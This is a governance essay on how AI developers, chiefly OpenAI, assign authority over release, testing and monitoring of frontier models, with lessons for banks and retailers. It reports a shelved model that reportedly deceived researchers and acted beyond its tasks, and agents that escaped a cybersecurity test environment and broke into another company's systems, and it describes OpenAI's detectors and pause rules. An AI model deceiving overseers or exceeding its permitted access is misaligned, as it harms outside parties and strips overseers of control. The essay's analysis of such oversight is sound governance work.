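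The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most powerful models. Signatories divide responsibility for risk among people who oversee it, own it, monitor it and provide assurance. In the code's suggested arrangement, an executive such as a chief risk officer monitors the risk and isn't also in charge of research or product development. The arrangement also includes an assurance role, which the head of internal audit could fill. These roles closely resemble the three lines model.

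Signatories to the code assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. The AI Act's duties mostly begin when a company puts a model on the EU market, so it is less clear how far the code applies to a model that only the developer's staff ever use.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets both sets of requirements. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", internal use where a model might circumvent oversight. This seems narrower than SB 53, which gives circumvention as one example of the risks from internal use. An agent that employees had instructed badly could also cause great harm without circumventing oversight. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees the risks for EU purposes. For details of who approves deployments, the document refers to the *Preparedness Framework*, under which the chief executive decides.

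### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety tests. The model was due in October, and OpenAI expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). In internal tests, it reportedly failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI confirmed the decision on September 28 and said the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

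The decision fits the *Preparedness Framework*, under which OpenAI can argue that a powerful model is safe by showing that it reliably follows instructions and displays very little deception. Test results like these would undermine both claims.

The case is good evidence that alignment tests can stop a product a developer wants to sell. It is weaker evidence on whether anyone can stop the chief executive, because there is no sign that the chief executive wanted to go ahead. A disagreement in which the advisers objected and leadership wanted to launch would be a harder test of the structure. OpenAI also had less to lose by stopping than it might have, since it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models the week before. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

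A developer that cancels a release must still decide whether employees may keep using the model. A model that exceeds its assigned tasks could do so on the developer's own systems, where it might have access to code and computers that customers can't reach. The developer should therefore record separate decisions on release and internal use, even if it bases both on the same test results.

### Authorization before testing

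In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation left their test environment and broke into another company's systems. Requiring approval before deployment couldn't have prevented this, because OpenAI was still testing the agents. If an agent is capable enough, testing it also needs approval beforehand.

OpenAI explains in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest. It had not monitored every test or training run in which a model used tools. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The error resembles putting an agent in too low a risk tier, because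 underestimating the risk led OpenAI to leave out a safeguard.

After the incident, OpenAI paused work in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. This form of training rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks, and OpenAI's largest planned run of it was still on hold in August.

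OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for tests and reinforcement learning with tools on all models above a set level of capability. Automated detectors look for behavior such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a detector raising a concern. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

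In September OpenAI went further and argued that developers should have to prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes a full safety case as a goal the company has not yet reached. By November, *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from OpenAI, set out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external release. The separation is useful because a model can be dangerous during research, before questions about customers come up.

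OpenAI's handling of its Critical threshold was less reassuring. In 2025 the company expected to update its framework before any model reached that level. The framework required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI still described the update as future work. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and described stronger safeguards for its release. The pauses show that OpenAI took the threshold seriously, but it was still working out what the threshold required when it already had a model it wanted to launch.

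### The conflict of interest at the top

A developer's chief executive is responsible for its revenue and competitive position, and also decides whether a model is safe enough to use. Executives at any company face some version of this conflict, but it is worse at an AI developer because the people who could suffer severe harm are mostly outside the company. An executive can budget for a possible $20,000 loss on refunds but not for thousands of deaths, and the people at risk have no say in the approval.

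Competition makes this harder. The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic no longer makes that promise unconditionally. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that an adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met most of them.

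A developer can also weaken or disband the team that assesses its risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July (cited in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Whichever account is right, an advisory group that depends on leadership for its members and staff has little protection against a reorganisation.

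Boards can provide some oversight of AI developers' agents. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the non-profit foundation that controls the company, can halt a release. But the committee learns about risks largely from the executives it oversees, and a board that meets occasionally can't follow every internal agent. Boards are better suited to reviewing the few most dangerous models and any case in which leadership rejects its advisers' recommendation.

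Outside evaluators can supply information that doesn't come through management. In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot in which four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, work inside the company to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes, interviews with employees and publication. Such evaluators can find faults the company missed, and publication makes those faults harder to ignore. But the evaluators can't stop a launch, and OpenAI controls their access.

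Jonas Schuett, a governance researcher, has proposed that frontier developers set up an internal audit function that reports to the board. Auditors would check, for example, whether the advisory group saw all the test results, whether leadership recorded its reasons for rejecting advice, and whether any internal agent had bypassed review. They wouldn't decide whether a particular model is safe. Their checks would help catch problems that outside evaluators may miss, since outside evaluators usually examine what the company shows them. Because internal auditors are employees, they need a board that will protect them.

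These checks work best together, but most of them don't limit the chief executive's authority to launch. A stronger arrangement would require the most dangerous models to get a second approval from someone who has no responsibility for products and whom the chief executive can't dismiss alone. This would delay some launches and could sometimes stop a safe one. Those drawbacks seem acceptable when a mistake could kill thousands of people, but requiring a second approval would be excessive for a new version of an ordinary coding assistant.

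### What ordinary companies can copy

A bank or retailer can, like AI developers, write down who recommends, who decides and who can reverse a decision. It can also give employees access to a summary of the reviewers' advice, which takes little effort and makes it harder for an executive to ignore an objection quietly. For the bank's lending agent, the summary might show that validators recommended a three-month trial and the executive approved a full launch instead.

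The rule for unresolved alarms also works well for the refund agent. If an alert takes 30 minutes to arrive and staff have another 30 minutes to clear it, the agent's hourly cap limits wrong payments in that time to $50,000. If nobody can tell after an hour whether the alarm is real, the agent stops by default, without the duty manager having to prove that something is wrong.

Companies should also require approval before testing an agent. During a trial, the refund agent can pay out real money if it has working credentials, and it can send real emails if it has internet access. Before the first trial, someone should confirm that the test environment can't reach live systems, or limit what the agent can do in those systems.

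The developers' capability thresholds don't suit ordinary companies. The refund agent could lose $1 million every day for a year and still fall well short of SB 53's $1 billion threshold, and even further short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. An ordinary company also rarely needs to establish whether a model could help build a weapon, and its supplier is better placed to test that.

Few companies can afford four teams of outside evaluators. But most of their reviewers don't work on the product that brings in the company's revenue, which is an advantage AI developers lack. A bank that cancels its refund agent still has a card business, so its executives are freer to listen when security or compliance objects.
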